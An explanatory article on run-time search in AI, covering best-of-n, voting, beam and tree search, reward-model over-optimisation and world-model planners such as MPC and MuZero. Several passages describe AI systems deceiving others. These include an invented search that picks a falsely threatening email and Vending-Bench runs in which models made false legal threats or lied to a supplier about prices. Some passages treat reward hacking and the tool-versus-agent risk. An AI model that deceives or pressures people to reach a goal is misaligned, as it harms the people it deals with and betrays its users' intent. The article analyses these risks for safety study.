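# Search over output sequences and search over predicted world states

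## What a run-time search is made of

In run-time search, an AI system generates several candidates and compares them before committing to one. The candidates may be texts, answers to a mathematics problem, moves in a game or sequences of actions for a robot. Chess programs have worked like this for decades. Developers of large language models now use a similar method because extra computation at run time often improves the answer without further training.

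Output-sequence search scores a candidate text by properties of the text itself, such as whether code is correct or a paragraph reads well, while world-state planning scores a candidate action by the future states a model predicts will follow from it. The difference matters for AI safety because researchers have long worried about systems that choose outputs for their effects on the world. Researchers disagree about how far this worry applies to a system that drafts a hundred answers and returns the neatest one.

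The alternative to searching is to use a policy on its own. A policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps a situation directly to an output or to probabilities over outputs. A language model that writes one reply and sends it is working as a policy, and so is a robot controller that turns each camera image into a motor command. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictive models in AI, contrasts a policy's single forward pass through a network with explicit search through possible futures. A policy can be very good, but any foresight it has was learned in training, and at run time it produces one output with no alternatives to compare it against.

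### The four parts

Every run-time search has a source of candidates, a scorer, a rule for spending computation, and something that happens to the winner. If $C$ is the set of candidates and $S$ the scorer, the search looks for

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} S(c),$$

the candidate with the highest score. The spending rule settles how large $C$ becomes and how carefully $S$ measures each member of it.

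Candidates usually come from a policy. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had a language model attempt each problem 128 times. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ. In *R-WoM* (2025), a paper on agents that operate a computer, the policy proposes several possible next actions, each with the reasoning behind it. Candidates can also be partial solutions, which some searches extend in stages, dropping the weak ones at each stage. The source of the candidates limits the result of the search, because a scorer can only select from the options it is given.

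The scorer gives each candidate a number that determines which one is chosen. It may be a program that runs tests, a separately trained network, or the same language model grading its own work, as in the experiments of Buvanesh and colleagues. The score is almost always a proxy for something the user cares about but cannot measure directly. *P(Yes)* (2026) distinguishes search error, where the procedure misses the best-scoring candidate, from score error, where it finds that candidate but the candidate is wrong. More searching helps with search error but cannot by itself fix score error.

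Buvanesh and colleagues found much the same split within the grading. With more rounds of grading, the rankings became steadier, but the systematic mistakes shrank at first and then levelled off, so some wrong solutions still ranked above right ones however many times the model graded them. Even with their best method, the accuracy of the selected answer was on average 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 attempts was correct. These results concern accuracy on mathematics, puzzles and code, and have no direct bearing on danger. They do show that the scorer and the amount of search are separate factors, and that improving one does not make up for a defect in the other.

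A spending rule can be as simple as "draw 128 candidates, grade each three times, stop", or it can adapt during the search. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) treats this as a budgeting problem in which generating and roughly scoring a candidate uses little of the budget, while sending it to a reliable verifier uses much more. Its algorithm enlarges the pool step by step and verifies only candidates near the top of the ranking. In planning, the rule also has to divide the budget between breadth (how many alternative actions to try) and depth (how many steps ahead to follow each).

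The winning candidate can then be used in several ways. Best-of-n sampling, the simplest output-sequence search, returns the top-scoring answer to the user. A planner may carry out the winning action. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe model predictive control, a cautious variant popular in robotics. It finds the best plan several steps ahead, executes only the first action, observes the actual result, and searches again from there. The result of a search can also serve as training data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays the move its search selects and trains its policy to imitate the search, so that a single pass through the policy later provides some of what once took a long computation.

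### World models and rollouts

A system can write ten drafts and delete nine without changing anything outside itself. Actions are harder to undo. A robot that has knocked a glass off the table cannot return to the moment before and try the other arm. Moerland and colleagues base their definition of a model on reversibility. They define it as reversible access to the way an environment behaves, which lets a planner return to the same state any number of times and try something else.

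A world model, then, predicts how an environment changes after an action. In the notation of Zidan and colleagues it is a learned function

$$(\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) = f_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the action, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ the predicted next state, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$ a predicted reward, and $\theta$ the parameters that training has set. Feed the predicted state back in with a further action and the function returns the state after that. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives about the most compact use of one: apply the model N times, then score the whole plan by a cost on the last predicted state, given the goal. *R-WoM* does something similar for computer use, running each candidate action a few steps forward and estimating a reward for the resulting sequence.

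The model has to represent only what is useful for prediction and control, as Zidan and colleagues stress. MuZero, a game-playing planner, predicts little beyond the quantities its planning needs. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of work on robots and other physical agents, defines a world model by its function rather than its architecture. Under this definition, a world model predicts how the task-relevant parts of an environment may evolve, given what has happened so far and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. A video generator may qualify if its footage represents how the task environment changes over time. A network that converts images and instructions into robot commands is primarily a policy.

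A world model only predicts what each action would lead to. To choose between actions, a search also needs a scorer that ranks them based on those predictions.

### Three emails to a late supplier

This example and its numbers are invented. A small manufacturer is waiting for parts from a late supplier. The manager asks an AI system for an email that will get the parts delivered by Friday. The system's policy drafts three emails. The first is polite and states the facts accurately. The second is firm, repeating the contract date and asking for a dispatch time today. The third says the manufacturer's lawyers will file suit tomorrow morning, which is false because nobody has spoken to a lawyer.

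| Email | Writing quality (out of 10) | Predicted chance of delivery by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and polite | 9.2 | 50% |
| Firm | 8.5 | 65% |
| False threat of a lawsuit | 6.8 | 80% |

Suppose the scorer grades each draft's clarity, grammar and tone from its text. The polite email wins with 9.2. If the scorer instead estimates the chance of delivery, it uses a world model of the supplier to predict what happens after each draft is sent. The model predicts whether a clerk opens the email and forwards it, whether a manager moves the order up the queue, and whether a truck leaves on Thursday or Monday. The score is the probability that the parts are in the warehouse on Friday, and the false threat wins with 80%.

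In both cases, the same policy wrote the same three drafts, including the threat. Each scorer graded all three, and finding the highest score took two comparisons. The threat wins under the delivery score because that score rewards whatever moves the parts and has no term for whether the email is true. The manager wanted the parts by Friday but did not want to get them by lying, and the 80% figure does not reflect that preference.

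This is a small case of goal-directed risk, the risk that an AI selects outputs because they steer the world toward an outcome its users did not intend. Here that outcome is a delivery obtained by deceiving the supplier. The definition depends on why the output was selected. A writing-quality grader that favors forceful prose might also rank the threat first, and the supplier would receive the same false email. But the grader would have selected it for its style, regardless of its effect on the supplier, so asking for the best-written letter to another supplier would be no more likely to produce whatever pressure happened to work there.

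Bad emails can also arise without search. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test in which language models ran a simulated vending-machine business, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, checked its stock once, before a delivery had arrived. It then wrote every day to accuse the supplier of taking the money and sending nothing, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from thirty days to one second. The supplier had sent the goods. Nothing in the record suggests that the model compared drafts by their likely effect, and the threats didn't help it, since the daily fee kept draining its account. This looks like a breakdown, and counting it as goal-directed risk would be a mistake.

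More recent agents come closer to the invented case. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model on its bank balance after a simulated year of business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports one run in which Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. Its current supplier had refused to give it that price. The false statement served the business, because the new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

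However, the testers use the bank balance as a final score, and the quoted emails do not show whether the model compared several drafts by their predicted results. A policy that learned the tactic in training could write the same sentence in one pass. The best performer in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 against $9,235 for Opus 5.5 and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. So a target that depends on consequences does not force a system to deceive. Whether a search selects a lie depends on the other candidates and how the scorer rates them.

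### Two hypotheses about where the risk lies

An older argument focused on what a system does with the best option once the search has found it. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated this by phone and email. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that a computer able to work out the results of different actions could just report them. His model was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. Karnofsky later described two programs that differ only after an identical first step, calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The "tool" then summarises the calculation for a person, while the "agent" executes the action.

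Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, replied that such a system would be unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next step toward some measurable goal and then takes it. His example was a program that queries which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to seize power than about someone accidentally causing harm by connecting it to such a program. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds an economic reason to expect people to make that connection, which is that they want a task done rather than instructions for doing it.

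When the winning email is displayed, a manager who sees the false threat can decline to send it. But the display doesn't affect which email the search ranks first, and a manager who is in a hurry, or who doesn't know whether the lawyers have been called, may send it anyway. That leaves two other parts of the search that the risk could come from.

One hypothesis is that risk grows with the amount of search, because a system that considers more options reaches stranger ones, including some that its designers never thought to rule out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues similarly, against Karnofsky, that a capable enough tool will contain its own search processes and planners, which may find dangerous plans even though the tool as a whole only answers questions. The rival hypothesis is that risk depends mainly on what the search scores. If so, the supplier example is typical, and changing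 the scorer can make a harmless search harmful even if the number of candidates stays the same.

The two hypotheses lead to different predictions if the email system drafts 3,000 emails instead of three. If the danger depends on the amount of search, it should rise under either scorer. If it depends on the scorer, the search for writing quality should produce a more polished letter, or at worst an oddly mannered one that scores well, while the search for delivery should find better and better ways to pressure a supplier. Quantity can still matter under the scoring hypothesis, because more search amplifies whatever the scorer rewards.

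Testing either hypothesis requires a measure of the amount of search. A simple one is the number of candidates or simulations that the system evaluates. The email system evaluates three candidates, Buvanesh and colleagues evaluate 128 per problem, and AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulated lines of play per move. This count is crude because it leaves out some of the computation. Moerland and colleagues multiply the 1,600 lines by a depth of roughly 200 to get about 320,000 calls to the model, and point out that even this omits the computation used by the neural-network evaluations. Grading the same 128 answers a second time also takes computation but adds no candidates. Still, the count applies to both texts and actions, so we can hold the amount of search fixed and change only the scorer.

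## Search over candidate texts and answers

The three supplier emails were produced by best-of-n sampling, with n equal to three. The model answers the same prompt n times, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Each candidate is a whole answer, which the scorer rates together with the prompt. Developers often train a model to produce text that a learned scorer rates highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-n as using the same scorer only to rerank finished text, with no further training of the model.

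Majority voting needs no separate scorer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, which samples several chains of reasoning, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. Each candidate is a final answer, such as a number, and its score is the number of samples that reached it. The method assumes that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting among 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

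Voting can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. If 30% of samples reach the right number and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the right number wins once there are enough samples. If 40% instead reach the same wrong number, more samples make that number more likely to win, so the textbook's statement that accuracy rises steadily with n cannot hold for every problem. Voting also needs answers that match exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than writing emails. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting where a numerical scorer would be expensive or unreliable.

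### Searching before the answer is finished

Both methods wait until the model has finished writing. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) notes that best-of-n gives the model no guidance while it writes, so an early mistake can make everything after it useless.

Beam search scores an answer in stages. As *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes it, the system keeps k partial solutions, called beams. In each round, it extends every beam with several possible next steps, scores the results and keeps the best k. When the solutions are complete, it returns the one with the highest accumulated score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) used four next steps per beam and at most 20 rounds, with a blank line marking the end of a step. With eight beams, those settings would produce 32 scored candidates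 per round and up to 640 in all. Because each candidate is unfinished, the scorer has to estimate from the prompt and the steps so far whether it is worth continuing.

Beam search never returns to a beam it has dropped, so a bad estimate can permanently eliminate a good candidate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems on which the search discards every candidate with the right opening unless the number of beams grows exponentially with the length of the answer. More beams can also hurt in practice. In the summarisation tests of *From r to Q* (2024), using two beams instead of one improved the summaries, but using more than two made them worse and much longer.

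Tree search can return to an earlier step when a branch looks hopeless. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), the candidate is a sequence of "thoughts", each a short passage of reasoning. The language model both proposes the next thought and grades the progress so far, while a standard algorithm such as depth-first search decides which branch to extend and when to go back. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) illustrates this with the puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Suppose the model first proposes 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so a good grader gives the branch a low score. The search then goes back and tries 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4, and finally 6 × 4 = 24.

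This looks much like planning, and *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes it in the vocabulary of classical search, with one mechanism that proposes and another that evaluates. But the states in the puzzle are stages of a calculation, and the score reflects whether the calculation can still reach the correct answer.

### Kinds of scorer

Some scorers run checks on each candidate. A test suite runs a candidate program and records which tests pass, and a proof checker verifies every inference in a formal proof. With a proof checker, a larger n gives more chances of finding a valid proof, but the checker does not verify that the theorem is the one the user wanted. A test suite is a weaker check because it covers only the cases somebody wrote.

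Most text has no such checker, so developers train a network to estimate quality. An outcome grader takes the question and the finished answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Beam and tree search need a step grader, usually called a process reward model, which scores the reasoning so far. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) writes the step grader as a function from a partial solution to a number between 0 and 1, and uses it to prune branches before the tree grows too large.

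Developers use preference models for the many requests that have no single right answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a network to predict those choices. The network can then give any answer a score, called a reward. This score can reflect helpfulness and tone, which no test suite measures, but it also reflects accidental patterns in the comparisons. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note in *From Curiosity to Caution* that such models are known to favour certain formatting and surface features whether or not the reasoning is sound.

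### A worked example with one flaw

In an invented example, a cook asks how long a large frozen turkey takes to thaw in the fridge. Of the policy's drafts, 60% are correct and suitably hedged ("four or five days, check the cavity for ice"), and the scorer gives them 8 out of 10. Another 39% are wrong but hedged, and get 5. The remaining 1% are wrong and very confident ("twelve hours, guaranteed"). They should also get 5, but the scorer adds four points for confident tone, so they get 9.

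A confident wrong draft wins whenever the pool contains at least one, which has probability $1 - 0.99^n$. A hedged wrong draft wins only if all $n$ drafts are hedged and wrong, which has probability $0.39^n$. Otherwise, the correct answer wins.

| Drafts (n) | Confident wrong answer wins | Correct answer wins | Average score of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 6.84 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 94.2% | 8.02 |
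| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% | 8.10 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% | 8.63 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 8.99 |

Picking the highest-scoring of five drafts gives a much better result than writing only one, but picking from 500 gives a very bad result, even though the score rises steadily down the table. This is over-optimisation, where the search is thorough enough to reliably find the scorer's mistake. An ordinary accuracy test might well miss that mistake, because the scorer is right about 99% of the policy's drafts.

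*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses the same arithmetic in a more worrying setting, where a safety filter removes candidates before a second scorer ranks the rest. If 1% of the policy's outputs are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the chance that one of them wins rises with n, as it does for the confident wrong answer. In general, when such answers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the output, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ draws for them to dominate, so a one-in-a-million flaw hardly matters when a system draws only ten candidates.

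### How often over-optimisation happens

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled pairs of answers, and on those labels they trained smaller proxy scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy and recorded the gold score of the winner. It rose at first and later fell, following

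$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. Distance grows slowly with n, so this sixty-fold increase in samples raises $d^2$ only from about 6 to about 10. Larger proxies generally gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the search but did not over-optimise more.

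The quality of the scorer also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons. The best gold score attainable at any n grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. If this held exactly, squaring M would increase the attainable gain by only about 41%.

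A model standing in for people only approximates their judgment, so problems with known answers provide a useful check. Huang, Block and colleagues (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025) had the small model Phi-3-Mini answer GSM8K problems and used four learned scorers to pick from 8,192 attempts. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the model without search, and the result of a fix they call pessimism.

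| Scorer | Parameters | Best-of-n | With pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Searching over thousands of attempts clearly helped with the two best scorers, but with the weakest scorer it gave worse results than returning one attempt at random.

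Huang and colleagues also explain the rise and fall mathematically. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the gap between best-of-n and a good comparison policy by

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where $C$ is larger when the policy seldom writes good answers and $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's typical error. The first term shrinks because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a bigger pool also contains more answers that the scorer misjudges. This is a worst-case bound, and they prove that some problems really do behave this badly. It does not follow that a given scorer will.

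Whether searching over more answers keeps helping depends on the scorer's errors at the very top of the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the highest-scoring of 64 answers is chosen, it comes from the top 1% of answers by score about half the time. Benchmarks that average over all answers hardly measure the scorer's accuracy in that range. Gui and colleagues also analyze a score that equals true quality plus independent random error. If the error follows a normal distribution, more search keeps helping. If extreme errors are common enough, the quality of the chosen answer eventually falls back to that of an average answer, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent answer.

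They then looked for such failures in 13 learned scorers on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 pairings, all on a single set of short Python problems. Even with a 340-billion-parameter scorer, picking the best of 32 programs gave accuracy 7.6 points lower than picking one at random. The rarity of these failures is reassuring for systems that draw a few dozen candidates, but it is weak evidence for n in the thousands, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating beyond the size of the pool. The failures are also somewhat less worrying because they occurred in code, one of the few domains where a system can run tests instead of relying on a learned scorer.

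### Repairs

The obvious remedy is to stop the search earlier. Gui and colleagues set a cap on n by looking at the top of the ranking in one half of the data, then checked it on the other half. On the six bad pairings, the cap raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with n = 32. Choosing a cap requires some answers whose true quality is known. HedgeTune, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), also requires such answers. It finds the setting at which further search stops helping.

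Khalaf and colleagues compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value the most. Their other remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. A higher score makes an answer more likely to be picked but doesn't guarantee it. They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a scorer deliberately made wrong for the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection gave only modest gains when choosing robot actions, where the errors came from wrongly predicted dynamics.

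Pessimism, the repair in the table above, limits how much a high score can multiply an answer's natural probability. With a limit of two, the confident turkey answer, which makes up 1% of drafts, could be selected at most about 2% of the time, however large n is. The limit also holds back rare, excellent answers.

Yu and colleagues consider that too conservative and penalise individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical answers. When its prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the scorer can rate reliably, so the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. With ordinary best-of-n, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512, while the penalised score gave 81.1% at the same n. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Adding the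 penalty held accuracy at 11.0%, and using the penalty alone, without the scorer, did better still at 22.1%.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a combined method, Best-of-Majority, which applies the scorer only to answers that many samples agree on. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often their answer beats a rival's, and offer a variant of best-of-n that provably avoids over-optimisation by that measure. But limiting the search does not correct the scorer. Wachi and colleagues make this point about safety filters, noting that a limit stops the search from amplifying unsafe answers that got past the filter but leaves those answers among the candidates.

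### What kind of failure this is

The confident turkey answer won because of its tone, and the forceful email might win for the same reason if the grader scored writing quality. A ruined dinner or an illness would be a real harm, but the search did not select the answer to cause it. Over-optimising a text scorer typically produces an answer that scores higher than it should, and such an answer need not push the world toward any particular outcome.

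The experiments fit the scoring hypothesis fairly well, because more search made the results worse when the scorer was poor and better when it was good. They are less informative about danger, because they measured correct answers and gold scores, and neither measure would have revealed a text that subtly manipulated its reader. Preference models are the most likely to give such a text the top score, since people sometimes prefer to be flattered. If a scorer were trained on what readers did afterwards, its scores would depend more directly on the text's consequences.

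### Search inside one long text

In all the methods so far, a program outside the language model keeps the list of candidates. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, do much of the search themselves. Before answering, they write a long chain of thought in which they may try an approach, find a contradiction, go back and try something else. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* calls this internal scaling, in contrast to external scaling, which uses sampling or a verifier. Graders can also work this way. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, the step grader wrote out its reasoning, and prompts such as "Did I miss something?" extended that reasoning for up to four rounds.

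If the model really compares alternatives in that text before committing to one, it is carrying out a run-time search. But an outside observer sees only one sample, so their count of candidates is n = 1 whether the model wrote down its first idea or rejected thirty others first. The length of the text is also a poor measure of search, since a long text may spell out a single attempt in full.

The scorer is also harder to find. In best-of-n, an engineer can run the scoring function on chosen examples and discover that it gives higher scores to a confident tone. Inside a chain of thought, the model drops an attempt because of something it learned in training, and the text may record the decision ("that can't be right") without the standard the model used. That standard can depend on more than properties of the text. For example, a model drafting an email to a supplier can write a sentence about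 how the supplier will probably react, and choose its wording accordingly.

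## Planning over predicted world states

World-state planning scores each candidate plan by its predicted outcome. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives the example of moving a cup to a certain spot. The planner predicts how several sequences of movements would end and chooses the one that leaves the cup closest to that spot. By contrast, a language model drafting an email to a supplier may predict the supplier's reaction in its chain of thought and then ignore the prediction.

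### Model-predictive control

Most robot planners use model-predictive control, which makes a new plan after every action. The number of steps it plans ahead is the horizon, $H$. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i\, \hat{r}_{i+1} + \gamma^H V(\hat{s}_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\hat{s}_{i+1}, \hat{r}_{i+1}) = f_\theta(\hat{s}_i, a_i).$$

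The sum adds up the predicted rewards. The discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. $V$ is a learned estimate of the total reward after the last predicted state. The constraint on the right is the world model, applied one step at a time from the current state $\hat{s}_0$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives this formula for TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots. Other planners minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes one example, an architecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

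A long horizon takes more computation and lets the model's errors build up over more steps, but a short horizon without $V$ ignores rewards beyond it. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, combined a short horizon with a learned $V$ in TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. They suggest that for a simulated humanoid, the rollout can handle precise joint movements while $V$ guides the direction of running. They plan only one step ahead early in training and lengthen the horizon as the model improves.

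In an invented example, a warehouse cart has one unit of battery charge left and two possible actions, deliver and charge. A delivery earns 4 points and uses one unit. Charging loses 1 point for the time it takes and fills the battery to three units. Once the battery is empty, the cart is stranded and neither action does anything. The final value is 4 points for each unit of charge left, because it allows one more delivery. There is no discount, and the horizon is two steps, which gives four possible plans.

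| Plan | Predicted rewards | Charge left | Final value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, deliver | 4 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Deliver, charge | 4 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Charge, deliver | −1 + 4 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Charge, charge | −1 − 1 | 3 | 12 | 10 |

Counting only the rewards, delivering first scores 4 points and charging first scores 3, but delivering first would strand the cart. Charging first scores higher once the final value is included, so the cart charges, reads its battery meter and plans again. If the meter shows three units, as the model predicted, a delivery scores highest in the new calculation.

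Suppose instead that the charger is broken and the meter still shows one unit. The planner starts from the correct charge but uses the same model, so charging again scores highest, with 11 points. The cart will keep trying the broken charger until somebody corrects the model, because replanning corrects only mistakes about the current state, not mistakes about what actions do.

### Refining the action sequences

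A robot's joints can move by any amount, so there are infinitely many possible action sequences. A computer can easily score four plans, but it can't score all of these, so the planner has to sample them.

The cross-entropy method does this in rounds. Suppose a planner is choosing the angle at which a robot should push a box. It samples angles from a bell curve centred on 0° with a spread of 30°. The world model predicts the result of each push, and the three best angles are 12°, 18° and 21°. The planner fits a new bell curve to them, centred on 17° with a spread of about 4°, and samples again. A real planner does this for every action in the sequence at once. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) uses the method for robot manipulation, with a model that represents the scene as a cloud of 3D particles and predicts how they will move.

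Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, is a close relative that gives better sequences more weight. In the version of Hansen and colleagues, the new centre is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i A_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\tau \phi_i},$$

where $A_i$ is one of the best sequences, $\phi_i$ is its total from the planning formula, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the total counts. They also keep the spread above a minimum, because a search that narrows too early can settle on a mediocre plan.

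*TD-MPC2* (2023) reports results on 104 control tasks, all with the same settings. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) lists the planner's defaults as a three-step horizon, six rounds, 512 samples per round and 64 sequences kept. With these defaults, the planner scores roughly 3,000 sequences and predicts more than 9,000 steps for each action the robot takes.

The cross-entropy method and MPPI use the results of each round to decide where to sample next, so after a few rounds they can reach sequences that the first round would almost never have produced. These 3,000 candidates can therefore move further from the starting point than 3,000 drafts in best-of-n, which are all drawn from the same policy.

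The starting point also affects the result. Hansen and colleagues begin each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step, and add sequences proposed by a learned policy. The search excludes a proposed sequence from the best group if the model predicts a poor result for it.

Sometimes the policy's proposals need little refinement. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (Chahe and Zhou, 2026) compared planned paths with recorded routes of real robots. With one of the two image encoders tested, the policy's paths ended an average of 3.02 metres from the recorded endpoint. Using the world model to pick the best of four proposals reduced this to 2.87 metres. Four rounds of MPPI gave 2.88 metres, but improved accuracy along the route.

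### One decision by MuZero

Board games and many video games offer a limited set of moves, so a planner can build a tree of possible futures. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed at DeepMind, does this without being told the rules. It uses three learned functions:

- The representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, $s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. This is a set of numbers that need not describe the screen or the board.
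- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state, $(r^k, s^k) = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, $(p^k, v^k) = f_\theta(s^k)$. The policy assigns a probability to each action, and the value estimates the future reward.

Suppose MuZero has to choose a move in Ms. Pac-Man. The representation function encodes the last 32 frames and 32 actions as a hidden state, which becomes the root of the search tree. MuZero then runs 50 simulations. Each one starts at the root and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches one the search hasn't tried. The dynamics function predicts the result of that move, and the prediction function evaluates the result.

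On the way down, each simulation picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of taking action $a$ so far, $P$ is the probability the policy gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum covers all actions $b$ available in state $s$. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. The second term is large for actions that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries them.

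In a simplified case with two moves, suppose the search has run 49 simulations, and results are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Move | Visits | Average result | Policy probability | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Right | 9 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.81 |

The last simulation goes right, even though left has the better average, because the search has tried right only nine times. When the simulation reaches a new state, MuZero passes the result back up the path. For a move that lies $m$ predicted steps above the new state, the result is

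$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_m + \gamma^m v,$$

the predicted rewards along the way plus the value at the end. MuZero averages this into $Q$ and adds one to $N$. If $G$ is 0.35, the average for right falls from 0.55 to 0.53 and its count rises to 10.

MuZero chooses its real move with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the move's visit count and $T$ is the temperature. A count is harder to distort than an average, because a single lucky simulation can give a move a high average but adds only one visit. MuZero goes left 80% of the time with $T = 1$, and 99.6% of the time with $T = 0.25$, the setting for the final part of training. It then makes the move, observes the next frames and starts a new search, as in model-predictive control.

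Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best earlier system without a world model on 42 of 57 Atari games. Extra search helped more in Go than in Atari. At Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gain was small and stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero played Atari well even with one simulation per move, which amounts to playing the policy's preferred move.

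### AlphaZero and Dreamer

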